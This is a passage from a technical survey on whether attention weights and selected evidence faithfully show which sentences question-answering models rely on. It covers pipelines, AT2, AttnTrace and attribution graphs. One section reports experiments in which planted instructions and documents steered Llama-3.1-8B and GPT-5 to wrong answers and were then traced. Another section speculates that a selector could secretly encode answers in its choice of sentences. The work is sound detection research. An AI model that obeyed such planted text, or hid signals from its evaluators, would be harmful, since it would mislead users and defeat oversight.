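| Answer lies outside the listed evidence | 11.6% | 1.5% |
| Answer changes when listed sentences are deleted | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| Answer changes when unlisted sentences are deleted | 16.4% | 13.9% |

Select & Forget almost eliminated answers from outside the listed evidence but lowered F1 by nearly four points. The last row hardly improved. The model zeroes the vectors only after its lower layers have processed the whole passage, so a vector it keeps may contain content from a sentence it drops, as in Multee. Deleting an unlisted sentence can also change which sentences the model lists. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, but a model that selects text before mixing any vectors avoids the first.

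Schuff and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge from the listed evidence whether answers were correct. Select & Forget increased the share of correct judgments by 9.2% over the side-by-side model, despite its lower F1. They argue that their removal score predicts people's performance better than F1 does. That may be true, but they ranked only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six.

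### Choosing the text first

In a select-then-answer pipeline, a selector reads the passage and passes some of its text to a second network, which has its own parameters and answers from that text. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful if the two networks are independent. For these models, ERASER therefore reports only answer scores and agreement with the human marks, not removal tests.

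Pipelines are hard to train because a selection is all or nothing. A small change in the selector's scores usually leaves the selected text the same, which gives gradient descent nothing to work with. One solution is to sample selections at random and reinforce those that lead to correct answers. Another is to train the selector on the human marks. DeYoung and colleagues tried both on MultiRC:

| Model | Answer F1 | Word overlap with marks (F1) |
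|---|---|---|
| Sampling, without marks | 0.648 | 0.000 |
| Sampling, with marks | 0.655 | 0.456 |
| Two recurrent networks, with marks | 0.614 | 0.140 |
| Two BERT networks, with marks | 0.633 | 0.412 |

Answer F1 here averages the F1 for answer choices labeled true and the F1 for those labeled false, so it isn't comparable with Multee's F1a.

In the first row, the selector's training broke down and the text it selected did not overlap with the marked words, yet the answers were about as good as any in the table. When other researchers trained this kind of model, it tended to select either the whole text or none of it. Selecting the whole text would have included the marked words, so this selector probably selected nothing, and the model answered from the question and the answer choice alone. If so, an empty list would be a faithful explanation of its answers, since the model used none of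 the text.

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler way to train a pipeline, called FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts. They then score each word, for example by the attention it receives in the next-to-last layer from the special token that BERT uses for classification. They keep either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch of text with the highest total score. For MultiRC, they kept 20% of the passage. Finally, they train a new classifier that sees only the question and the text they kept.

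FRESH can use attention to choose the text without assuming that attention is faithful. If the attention weights pick out useless words, the new classifier will answer badly, but it still can't have used any other words from the passage. This guarantee doesn't extend to the first classifier, which may have relied on different text.

On MultiRC, a classifier that read the full text had an F1 of 0.68. FRESH scored 0.63 when it selected text by attention and up to 0.67 when it used gradients, so discarding four-fifths of the passage lowered F1 by one to five points. But the selected text was not very informative to people. When Jain and colleagues asked workers to judge 100 answer choices from excerpts, the workers were right 69% of the time with unbroken excerpts from FRESH, 65% with random excerpts of the same kind, and 87% with the human-marked text. Training the final classifier on random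 excerpts as a control would show how much of the 0.67 depends on choosing the text well.

### Answering from each sentence alone

*Why do you think that?* describes a model without a separate selector. BERT reads the question and an answer choice together with one sentence of the passage at a time. For each sentence, it produces one score for "true" and one for "false", and the larger score is the model's confidence in that sentence. The model lists the sentence with the highest confidence as its evidence and gives that sentence's higher-scoring label as the answer. It can also select no sentence.

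The model learns which sentences to trust from the answers, without human marks. Softmax turns the confidences into weights *wᵢ*, and training minimizes

L = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the answer loss when the model reads only sentence *i*. Suppose two sentences have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With equal weights the total is 0.7, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.3. Training therefore raises the model's confidence in sentences that lead to correct answers. The formula is the attention-mass loss with ℓᵢ in place of the label "unmarked", and it too favors putting all the weight on one sentence. However, these weights multiply losses during training, not sentence vectors, so they don't mix the content of different sentences.

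The model scores each sentence separately and takes its answer from the highest-scoring one, so deleting any other sentence leaves the answer unchanged. Those other sentences therefore have a leave-one-out importance of exactly 0. Deleting the highest-scoring sentence changes the answer only if the next-highest gives a different one.

The researchers also built a version that can select up to two sentences, and trained both versions with and without a BCE loss on the marked sentences. The table gives their MultiRC results, averaged over three training runs. F1a is again the average for true and false answer choices.

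| Model | Answer F1a | Overlap with marked sentences (F1) | Right answer and at least one marked sentence | Right answer and all marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full passage | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| One sentence, no marks | 65.2 | 21.4 | 23.3% | 0% |
| One sentence, with marks | 67.4 | 46.1 | 54.0% | 0% |
| Up to two, no marks | 66.7 | 27.5 | 31.2% | 0.1% |
| Up to two, with marks | 65.5 | 51.4 | 55.7% | 7.1% |

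Training on the marks roughly doubled the overlap and made little difference to the answers. The doubling is partly due to one unlucky run among the three single-sentence models trained without marks. That model never chose a marked sentence, while the overlap of the other two averaged about 32. An overlap of 46.1 is also better than it looks, because every MultiRC question has at least two marked sentences and a model that chooses only one can't score much above 60.

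The model in the failed run probably always chose to use no sentence, since even random choices would select a marked sentence about one time in six. It still had an F1a of 60.9, compared with 36.3 for always giving the more common label. The question and the answer choice seem to contain enough clues to get most of the score, which would also explain the first row of the ERASER table.

Supervision mainly changed the evidence for answer choices that the model rejected. The best single-sentence models chose a marked sentence for 36.2% of correctly rejected choices without supervision and 80.3% with it. For correctly accepted choices, the share rose only from 79.4% to 86.5%. A model can reject "Velby" simply because no sentence supports it, so it can select almost any sentence and still reject that choice correctly.

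Without supervision, the two-sentence model chose a single sentence 99% of the time; with supervision, it chose two 51.4% of the time. The researchers looked at cases where both versions gave the same answer and the supervised one selected the same sentence plus another. When the answer was "true", the supervised model gave the same answer from the shared sentence alone in 96.8% of cases, so it seldom needed the extra one. The extra sentence mattered more when the answer was "false". The researchers suggest that supervision can make a model select a sentence because the relevance loss rewards it, not because the answer requires it. Hard selection doesn't prevent this, since it limits what the model can read but doesn't make it use everything it selects.

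### The cost when a question needs several sentences

A model that reads one sentence at a time can't connect Ruth Amsel to Kelsby. It may accept "Kelsby" because sentence 3 mentions that town, but it could equally accept "Velby" if the passage included the decoy about the Orrin workshop. The two-sentence version helps little, because BERT still reads each sentence separately and the model then combines the two vectors by taking the larger value in each position.

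The MultiRC scores don't reflect this drawback because BERT did no better with the full passage. The researchers grouped the test examples by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly, then tested BERT with the full passage on each group. Its F1a was 93.3 on the 2,314 examples all three had answered correctly and 11.8 on the 641 none had. If BERT had often combined sentences, it should have answered many of those 641 correctly. It made mostly the same mistakes as the single-sentence models, which suggests that it used the same clues.

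On two other tasks, limiting the model to a single sentence lowered its score by very different amounts. On FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a Wikipedia text and one sentence is nearly always enough, the single-sentence model trained without human marks scored 90.1 and BERT scored 90.2. On film reviews, which often mix praise and criticism, the single-sentence model scored 53.3 and BERT scored 90.1. Training on human marks raised the single-sentence model's score on reviews to 85.6, because it learned to pick sentences that sum up the verdict.

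A pipeline can reduce this problem by selecting several sentences and reading them together. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, trained a selector for HotpotQA that picks sentences one after another, so that each choice can depend on the previous one. A separate BERT model then answers from the selected text. For training, they built example chains automatically by linking sentences that share a name or a paragraph, rather than using the human marks.

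| Text the answering part reads | Average sentences | Contains the answer | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chain | 2.0 | 76.3% | 66.0 |
| Five best chains combined | 3.2 | 88.1% | 70.3 |
| Human-marked sentences | 2.4 | 100% | 75.4 |

If the selector leaves out a sentence that the answering part needs, the answering part can't recover it. A network with soft weights could still make some use of a sentence it had underrated. Adding about one sentence per question closed nearly half of the gap between the best chain and the marked sentences, but made the evidence less specific.

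Chen and colleagues found that the selector also benefits from context. The answer F1 was 65.5 when the selector read each sentence within its paragraph and 60.2 when it read each sentence alone. But if the selector reads sentences in context, the sentences it doesn't select may still affect the answer.

### What the choice of sentences can reveal

Suppose the Kelsby passage includes the decoy "The Orrin workshop stands in Velby." A selector reads the whole passage, uses sentence 1 to link Ruth Amsel to the Fenner workshop, and passes on only "The Fenner workshop stands in Kelsby." The answering part receives the name of only one town and answers "Kelsby". If we delete sentence 1, the selector may pass on the Orrin sentence instead, which would change the answer to "Velby". The system as a whole relied on sentence 1, although the answering part never read it and the listed evidence doesn't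 include it.

In an extreme case, the selector could encode the answer in its selection, for example by passing on the first sentence of the passage for "true" and the last for "false". The answering part could learn this code and ignore the content of the sentences. This possibility is inferred from the design, not from experiments. It is a greater concern when the same answer loss trains both parts, because that loss rewards the selector for any signal that helps. FRESH removes this incentive by training its parts separately. But the attention in its first classifier may still fall on different kinds of text for true and false choices, and the new classifier could learn to exploit the difference. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why it selected a particular text.

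A removal test can detect this kind of reliance if the experimenter deletes an unselected sentence from the original passage and reruns both the selector and the answering part. Rerunning only the answering part would not detect it, because that part never receives the unselected sentences.

### Correct evidence that the model never connected

A model can select all the right sentences and give the right answer without combining them. As described earlier, Trivedi and colleagues found that XLNet could get most of its HotpotQA answer score without having both supporting facts at once. They also found that it could identify the evidence without having both supporting paragraphs together. When they trained it on versions of each question that lacked one of the two paragraphs and merged the evidence it found in each version, it reached an F1 of 91.2 for the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for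 the supporting sentences.

In the Kelsby passage, a model could select sentence 1 because it names Ruth Amsel and sentence 3 because it names a town, without using the fact that both mention the Fenner workshop. A high evidence score therefore doesn't show that the model connected the two sentences, whether the score comes from a classifier that runs alongside answer prediction or from a hard selector.

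Trivedi and colleagues point out that their test can be unfair to a model that already knows one of the two facts, even if the model properly connects them when both are present.

They also proposed a harder version of HotpotQA. Each question comes with three texts, one containing both supporting paragraphs and two with one of them missing. The model must say whether each text is sufficient to answer the question, and it gets no credit for its answer unless it is right about all three. XLNet could reach an answer F1 of 40.7 on this version without connecting the facts, down from 59.8 on the original. A model that picks sentence 3 and answers "Kelsby" would fail this test if it still judged the passage sufficient after the sentence about Ruth Amsel was removed.

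## Can attention in large language models show which sentences they used?

Multee gives each sentence a single weight, but a large language model does not. Each of its layers contains many attention heads, and every head computes new weights for each token the model writes. The small Llama model used in *RCStat* (2025) has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 sets of weights for every token of the answer. Those weights apply to words and punctuation marks, so anyone who wants sentence weights has to construct them, and different methods can identify different sentences.

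### From word weights to a sentence score

The usual first step is to add up a head's weights over all the words of a sentence and average the result over the words of the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define this for head *h* and sentence *s* as

Aₕ(s) = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ aₕ(i, j)

Here aₕ(i, j) is the weight the head gives to word *i* of the passage while the model writes word *j* of the answer. The sums run over the words of the sentence and the *n* words of the answer.

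The simplest way to combine the heads is to average them. Suppose a model with only four heads reads the Kelsby passage and answers "Kelsby". Sentences 2 and 4 get no attention, and the rest is divided like this:

| Head | Sentence 1 (Amsel, workshop) | Sentence 3 (workshop, Kelsby) | Sentence 5 (wooden cases) | Outside the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
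| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

If head A copies the town's name into the answer and the other heads do unrelated work, the average across heads is misleading because it ranks the sentence about wooden cases first.

Sentence length also affects the ranking. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that divides each text's total by its number of words. Sentence 3 has six words and sentence 5 has nine, so their scores become 0.038 and 0.028, and sentence 3 now ranks first. The divided score measures the average attention per word instead of the sentence's total, and neither is obviously the right equivalent of a sentence weight.

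### When averaging works and when it fails

In earlier experiments that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, average attention was nearly as good as removal-based methods for some language models and very inaccurate for others. In their own tests, it did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They suggest that some attention heads are more useful for this purpose than others. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of a football game and answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

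Wang and colleagues identify two more problems. Attention within a text tends to gather on a few tokens, such as periods, so averaging over every word can dilute the useful signal. Attention also spreads out when several texts support the same answer. They prove an upper limit on the attention a head can give any one token in this situation. In the simplest case, where the head cannot distinguish between *m* tokens, each can receive at most 1/*m* of its attention.

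This spreading makes each source harder to find, but it avoids a worse problem with leave-one-out tests, which can score every copy of a repeated fact as 0. Wang and colleagues show the difference in *AttnTrace*. They planted text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer and checked whether each method could find it. In the long passages of MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, they inserted the same instruction five times. For HotpotQA, they used five planted documents among 50 retrieved ones. The table shows the share of the five highest-ranked texts that were planted.

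| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM (several removal methods combined) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, when one copy was removed, the other four could still produce the wrong answer. AttnTrace improves on the plain average by counting only the five most heavily weighted tokens of each text. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the texts, so that copies split the attention less often.

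Finding planted text is better evidence than matching human marks, because the planted text had changed the answer. Wang and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed text. With three copies of the instruction in each MuSiQue passage, the model gave the planted answer 77% of the time. After they removed the five texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, this fell to 1%.

However, a planted instruction is unusually conspicuous. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary sentences to find out whether an open model can be used to explain a closed one, since the companies that run most widely used models don't let outsiders see attention weights. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two answers. They then compared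 five open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

| Comparison between two models | Median share of variation explained (r²) |
|---|---|
| Average attention on each sentence in both | 0.904 |
| Removal effects in both | 0.399 |
| Attention in one, removal effects in the other | 0.005 |

The models attended to nearly the same sentences, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about the effects of removing sentences in another. This also limits how well a model's attention could predict its own removal effects. If these three medians described a single pair of models, the r² for that prediction could mathematically be no higher than about 0.14.

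The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, though, because removing a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds, while attention is never negative. Chlenski and colleagues also measured how far each removal moved a model's final internal representation. That measure ignores direction too, and its median r² with other models' removal effects was only 0.065. Comparing attention with the size of the change in log-odds, regardless of direction, would be a fairer test.

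The planted texts had no such problem, because they all supported the same answer. Attention in Llama-3.1-8B could even identify the texts behind closed models' answers. GPT-5 gave the planted answer to 60% of the MuSiQue questions, and to none after Wang and colleagues removed the texts that AttnTrace had identified using Llama. Average attention therefore seems much better at finding a few texts that largely determine the answer than at ranking ordinary sentences by how much each one matters.

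### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the average with a weighted sum. Their method, Attribution with Attention or AT2, gives every head *h* its own coefficient θₕ and scores a sentence as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕAₕ(s)

In the four-head example, coefficients of 1 for head A and 0 for the others would give sentence 3 a score of 0.80 and sentences 1 and 5 scores of 0.05 each. The same coefficients apply to every passage, so researchers have to learn them only once per model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients, one for each head.

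The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about a text, or carries out another instruction that uses one.
2. The researchers remove a random half, on average, of the text's tokens and measure the new probability of the same answer. They repeat this with 32 different random selections.
3. For each selection, they add up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remain. This sum is the prediction of how probable the answer should still be.
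4. They adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, which they first convert to log-odds.

They used 2,000 training examples and ran the model 64,000 times in total. All coefficients start equal, so AT2 is the same as average attention before training. To remove a token, they blocked attention to it in every head and layer. This prevents the token's content from reaching the answer through another word's vector, which could happen if they blocked attention in only one layer.

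Unlike training with a relevance loss, AT2 leaves the model unchanged. It learns how to interpret the model's existing attention from the measured effects of removing sentences instead of from human marks. If a model answers "Kelsby" just because it is the only town in the passage, removing sentence 1 hardly changes the answer, so AT2's training favors heads that ignore that sentence, even though a person would mark it as relevant. When AT2's scores predict the effects of removals on new examples, they are therefore evidence of which sentences the model relies on.

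*RCStat* also uses only some of the heads, but it selects them by a statistic of their attention on the given text. Because this selection involves no removals, it takes less computation, but it is also less certain that the chosen heads reflect which sentences the model relies on.

### How well AT2 predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 with two measures. One is the top-*k* drop, which is how much the log probability of the answer falls when they remove the *k* highest-scoring sources. It is a log-scale version of comprehensiveness. They used *k* = 5.

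The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a method's scores on random removals of sources. For each removal, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources, as in training, and then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. In the earlier removal example, a method might give sentence 3 a score of 0.8, sentence 1 a score of 0.2 and the others 0.

| Sentence removed | Sum of remaining scores | Probability of "Kelsby" |
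|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The three removals have the same order in both columns, so the LDS over them is 1. The LDS depends on the scores of all sentences, while the top-*k* drop depends only on which sentences rank highest.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate linear model to many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. AT2 also worked well on whole sentences, although it was trained only on removals of single tokens.

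The learned coefficients suggest why averaging fails on some models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers mixes in many less useful heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest coefficients are spread more evenly across layers.

After training, AT2 takes less than half the time of one run of the language model. Fitting a separate linear model takes at least 32 runs per answer to reach similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less computation overall, including its training, after about 2,000 answers.

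In a test on HotpotQA, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model to answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved answer F1 more than selecting passages by average attention or by a separate linear model fitted to 32 removals. As with the document scores in Atlas, this shows that high-scoring passages are useful, but not that the model relied on them for its first answer.

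Wang and colleagues found that AT2 doesn't always beat average attention. When they looked for planted text in MuSiQue, 87% of the texts that AT2 ranked highest were planted, compared with 77% for average attention. On HotpotQA, AT2 did worse, with 66% compared with 75% for average attention. They suggest that different tasks may depend on different heads. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained AT2 on the task itself or on a general collection of instructions. Both findings could be right if planted documents differ more from the training examples than one ordinary dataset differs from another.

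AT2 has limits that better training might not remove. Because it adds up sentence scores, it can't represent sentences that matter only in combination, or duplicates that can substitute for each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention helps determine the probabilities of all the words a model could write next, not just the one it writes. If one sentence placed a workshop in Kelsby and another placed a different workshop in Velby, a model that gave the two towns similar probabilities would probably attend to both sentences, whichever town it named.

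AT2 also learns only how sentences compare within the same text. A correlation doesn't change if all the scores double, so AT2 isn't trained to score every sentence low when none of them mattered. The LDS doesn't measure this fault, because it too compares removals from one text at a time. The fault does show up in the top-*k* drop, because removing the highest-ranked sentences barely lowers the probability of the answer when no sentence mattered.

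### A single head that finds the answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the few attention heads that carry an answer from the text, instead of weighting all the heads. They built 1,000 questions with passages in which they replaced the true answer with a false one. For example, if a passage says that the Space Needle is in New York and the model answers "New York", the model must have used the passage and not what it learned in training.

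They then ran each model on the original question and on a corrupted version with unrelated names. They copied the output of one component, such as an attention head, from the corrupted run into the original run and measured how much this lowered the probability of the answer. Copying about ten heads together reduced that probability to below 5% on average. They tested Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.

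In each model, at least one of these heads put its attention almost entirely on the answer's words in the passage. Basu and colleagues used one such head in AttnAttrib, a method that identifies the source of each answer word as the sentence containing the head's highest weight. AttnAttrib matched the correct source sentences better than the alternatives they tested, which included gradients and asking the model to cite its source. When they asked two of the models for longer answers, removing the sentences that AttnAttrib chose changed the log probability more than removing those chosen by the other methods.

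The results on multi-hop HotpotQA questions are less impressive. The table shows the average F1 for finding the supporting text.

| Hops | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

HotpotQA questions mostly link two paragraphs, so the higher hop counts are probably numbers of supporting sentences rather than reasoning steps. Basu and colleagues also note that the groups differ in size, especially above two hops, so small differences between rows may mean little.

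A head that locates the answer should show some decline. In the Kelsby passage, it would attend to the town's name in sentence 3 and could ignore sentence 1, which says where Ruth Amsel works. A method that found only the sentence containing the answer would have an F1 of at most 0.67 with two marked sentences and 0.33 with five. The researchers suggest searching for heads again with multi-hop questions.

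The linking fact may still have affected the answer through earlier layers, for example by leading the head to attend to Kelsby rather than Velby. So one head's attention can be good evidence of where the model found the words of its answer without showing everything the answer depended on.

### When the model already knows the answer

Basu and colleagues made a second set of questions by replacing the answer in the passage with a dash. One passage described Vinson Massif, the highest mountain in Antarctica, as "Located in —". The models could then answer only from memory. Doing so used a largely different set of components, and disrupting the answers took more than 30 heads instead of about ten.

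The head that normally finds the answer still attended strongly to the dash, which stood where the answer belonged. A reader who took this attention as a sign of reliance would conclude that the model got "Antarctica" from that sentence, but the sentence didn't name the continent, so the answer came from elsewhere. The dash is an artificial case, and the words around it may have helped the model recall the fact. Even so, the case shows that a head can attend strongly to a place in the text that doesn't contain the answer.

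The researchers could make the models use that place by multiplying the highest attention scores on the passage by ten, before the softmax, in three important layers. The models then answered with the words in the passage 92% of the time. So the amount of attention can affect the source of an answer, but the head's unmodified attention was not enough to prevent an answer from memory.

Removal tests, by contrast, can underrate a sentence that states a familiar fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* measured this effect with four removal-based methods. The researchers wrote passages for 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each passage combined three pieces of text that they would later use for fine-tuning with three that they wouldn't. They compared how each method ranked the pieces before and after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models.

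The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. Two random orders of six pieces would score about 0.3, so in the worst cases the rankings had little in common. The researchers also adapted the methods to predict whether the model had learned each piece of text in fine-tuning. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

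They argue that a faithful method should keep its ranking of sentences when the model learns the same information, because the text still supports the answer. That requirement is reasonable for deciding which sentences to cite but wrong for measuring reliance, since a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the sentence that states it.

The study didn't test attention, but the dash experiment suggests that attention would often remain high where removal scores fall. AT2 learned from removals, but it would probably have the same weakness because its coefficients don't depend on what the model knows about a particular question. It also has to rank some sentence first even if none matters. A direct check is to ask the question again without the passage. If the model gives the same answer with similar confidence, high attention on a sentence is poor evidence that the answer came from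 that sentence.

### Sentences that act through the model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a model reads the Kelsby passage and first writes, "Ruth Amsel works at the Fenner workshop." It then answers, "So she works in Kelsby." The answer may depend on the intermediate step and on sentence 3 of the passage, without using sentence 1 directly. Attention from the answer to the passage would then miss sentence 1, even though the intermediate step came from it.

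Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the steps. They first score how much each earlier sentence directly influenced each sentence that the model wrote. They set negative scores to 0 and scale the rest so that the influences on each new sentence add up to 1. The total influence of a passage sentence *s* on the answer is then

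total(answer, s) = direct(answer, s) + Σᵣ direct(answer, r) × total(r, s)

where *r* runs over the model's intermediate steps. For example, suppose the answer takes 0.6 of its influence from the reasoning step and 0.4 from sentence 3, while the step takes 0.9 from sentence 1 and 0.1 from sentence 3.

| | Direct influence on the answer | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
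| Sentence 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 |

Any method can supply the direct scores. Walker and Ewetz tried five, including one that multiplies attention, summed over all heads and layers, by integrated gradients (a gradient method that averages over gradually altered inputs). They removed the prompt's sentences in ranked order and measured the average probability of the original output, so a lower score is better. These are the results on MorehopQA, a dataset that requires the model to find facts and then reason with them:

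| Source of the direct scores | Llama 3 8B, direct only | Llama 3 8B, with steps | Qwen 3 8B, direct only | Qwen 3 8B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Including the steps improved every score here and in all their other deletion tests. Adding attention to integrated gradients made little difference, and the attention scores with the steps were still worse than the removal scores without them. Like other deletion tests, this one favors removal methods, but it doesn't similarly favor integrated gradients alone over integrated gradients with attention. Summing over all the heads may have hidden the useful ones, as in the four-head example. No one seems to have combined these graphs with AT2's learned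 coefficients.

The graph is a simplified model of how influence spreads, and Walker and Ewetz say it doesn't directly describe the network's internal computation. The graph also can't show which sentences counted against the answer, because the method discards negative scores.

When a passage sentence affects the answer through a reasoning step, the effect of deleting the sentence depends on whether the model keeps that step or has to write it again. If an experimenter deletes sentence 1 but keeps the model's statement that Ruth Amsel works at the Fenner workshop, the answer should barely change. If the model has to write its reasoning again, it may no longer answer "Kelsby". Direct attention scores are closer to the first experiment, and total influence is closer to the second.

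Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to the reasoning text of a small DeepSeek model, treating the sentences of that text as additional sources for the final response. AT2 again did about as well as fitting the results of many removals for each response. The method identifies the reasoning steps that directly influenced the response, but it doesn't trace them back to the passage.

Reasoning also changes what a peaked attention weight means. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, in a four-layer network with eight heads per layer that counts how often a character appears. When the network answers at once, broad heads spread attention over all the occurrences, but when it writes out its count, targeted heads attend to one occurrence at a time.

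The researchers disabled the heads that scored highest on each pattern and, as a control, disabled other heads. Without reasoning, disabling the top four broad heads left 7% of the final counts correct, compared with an average of 15% for the controls. With reasoning, disabling the top eight targeted heads reduced accuracy at finding the next occurrence to 68.2%, compared with 77.3% for the controls. Each difference amounts to only about eight examples, so the results are modest evidence that attention patterns identify the heads that matter for these tasks.

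If question-answering models work in a similar way, they may attend mostly to one sentence during a reasoning step, even though the whole answer uses several. Identifying all of those sentences would then require following the weights across every step, because attention at the last word would show only the sentences used at that point.
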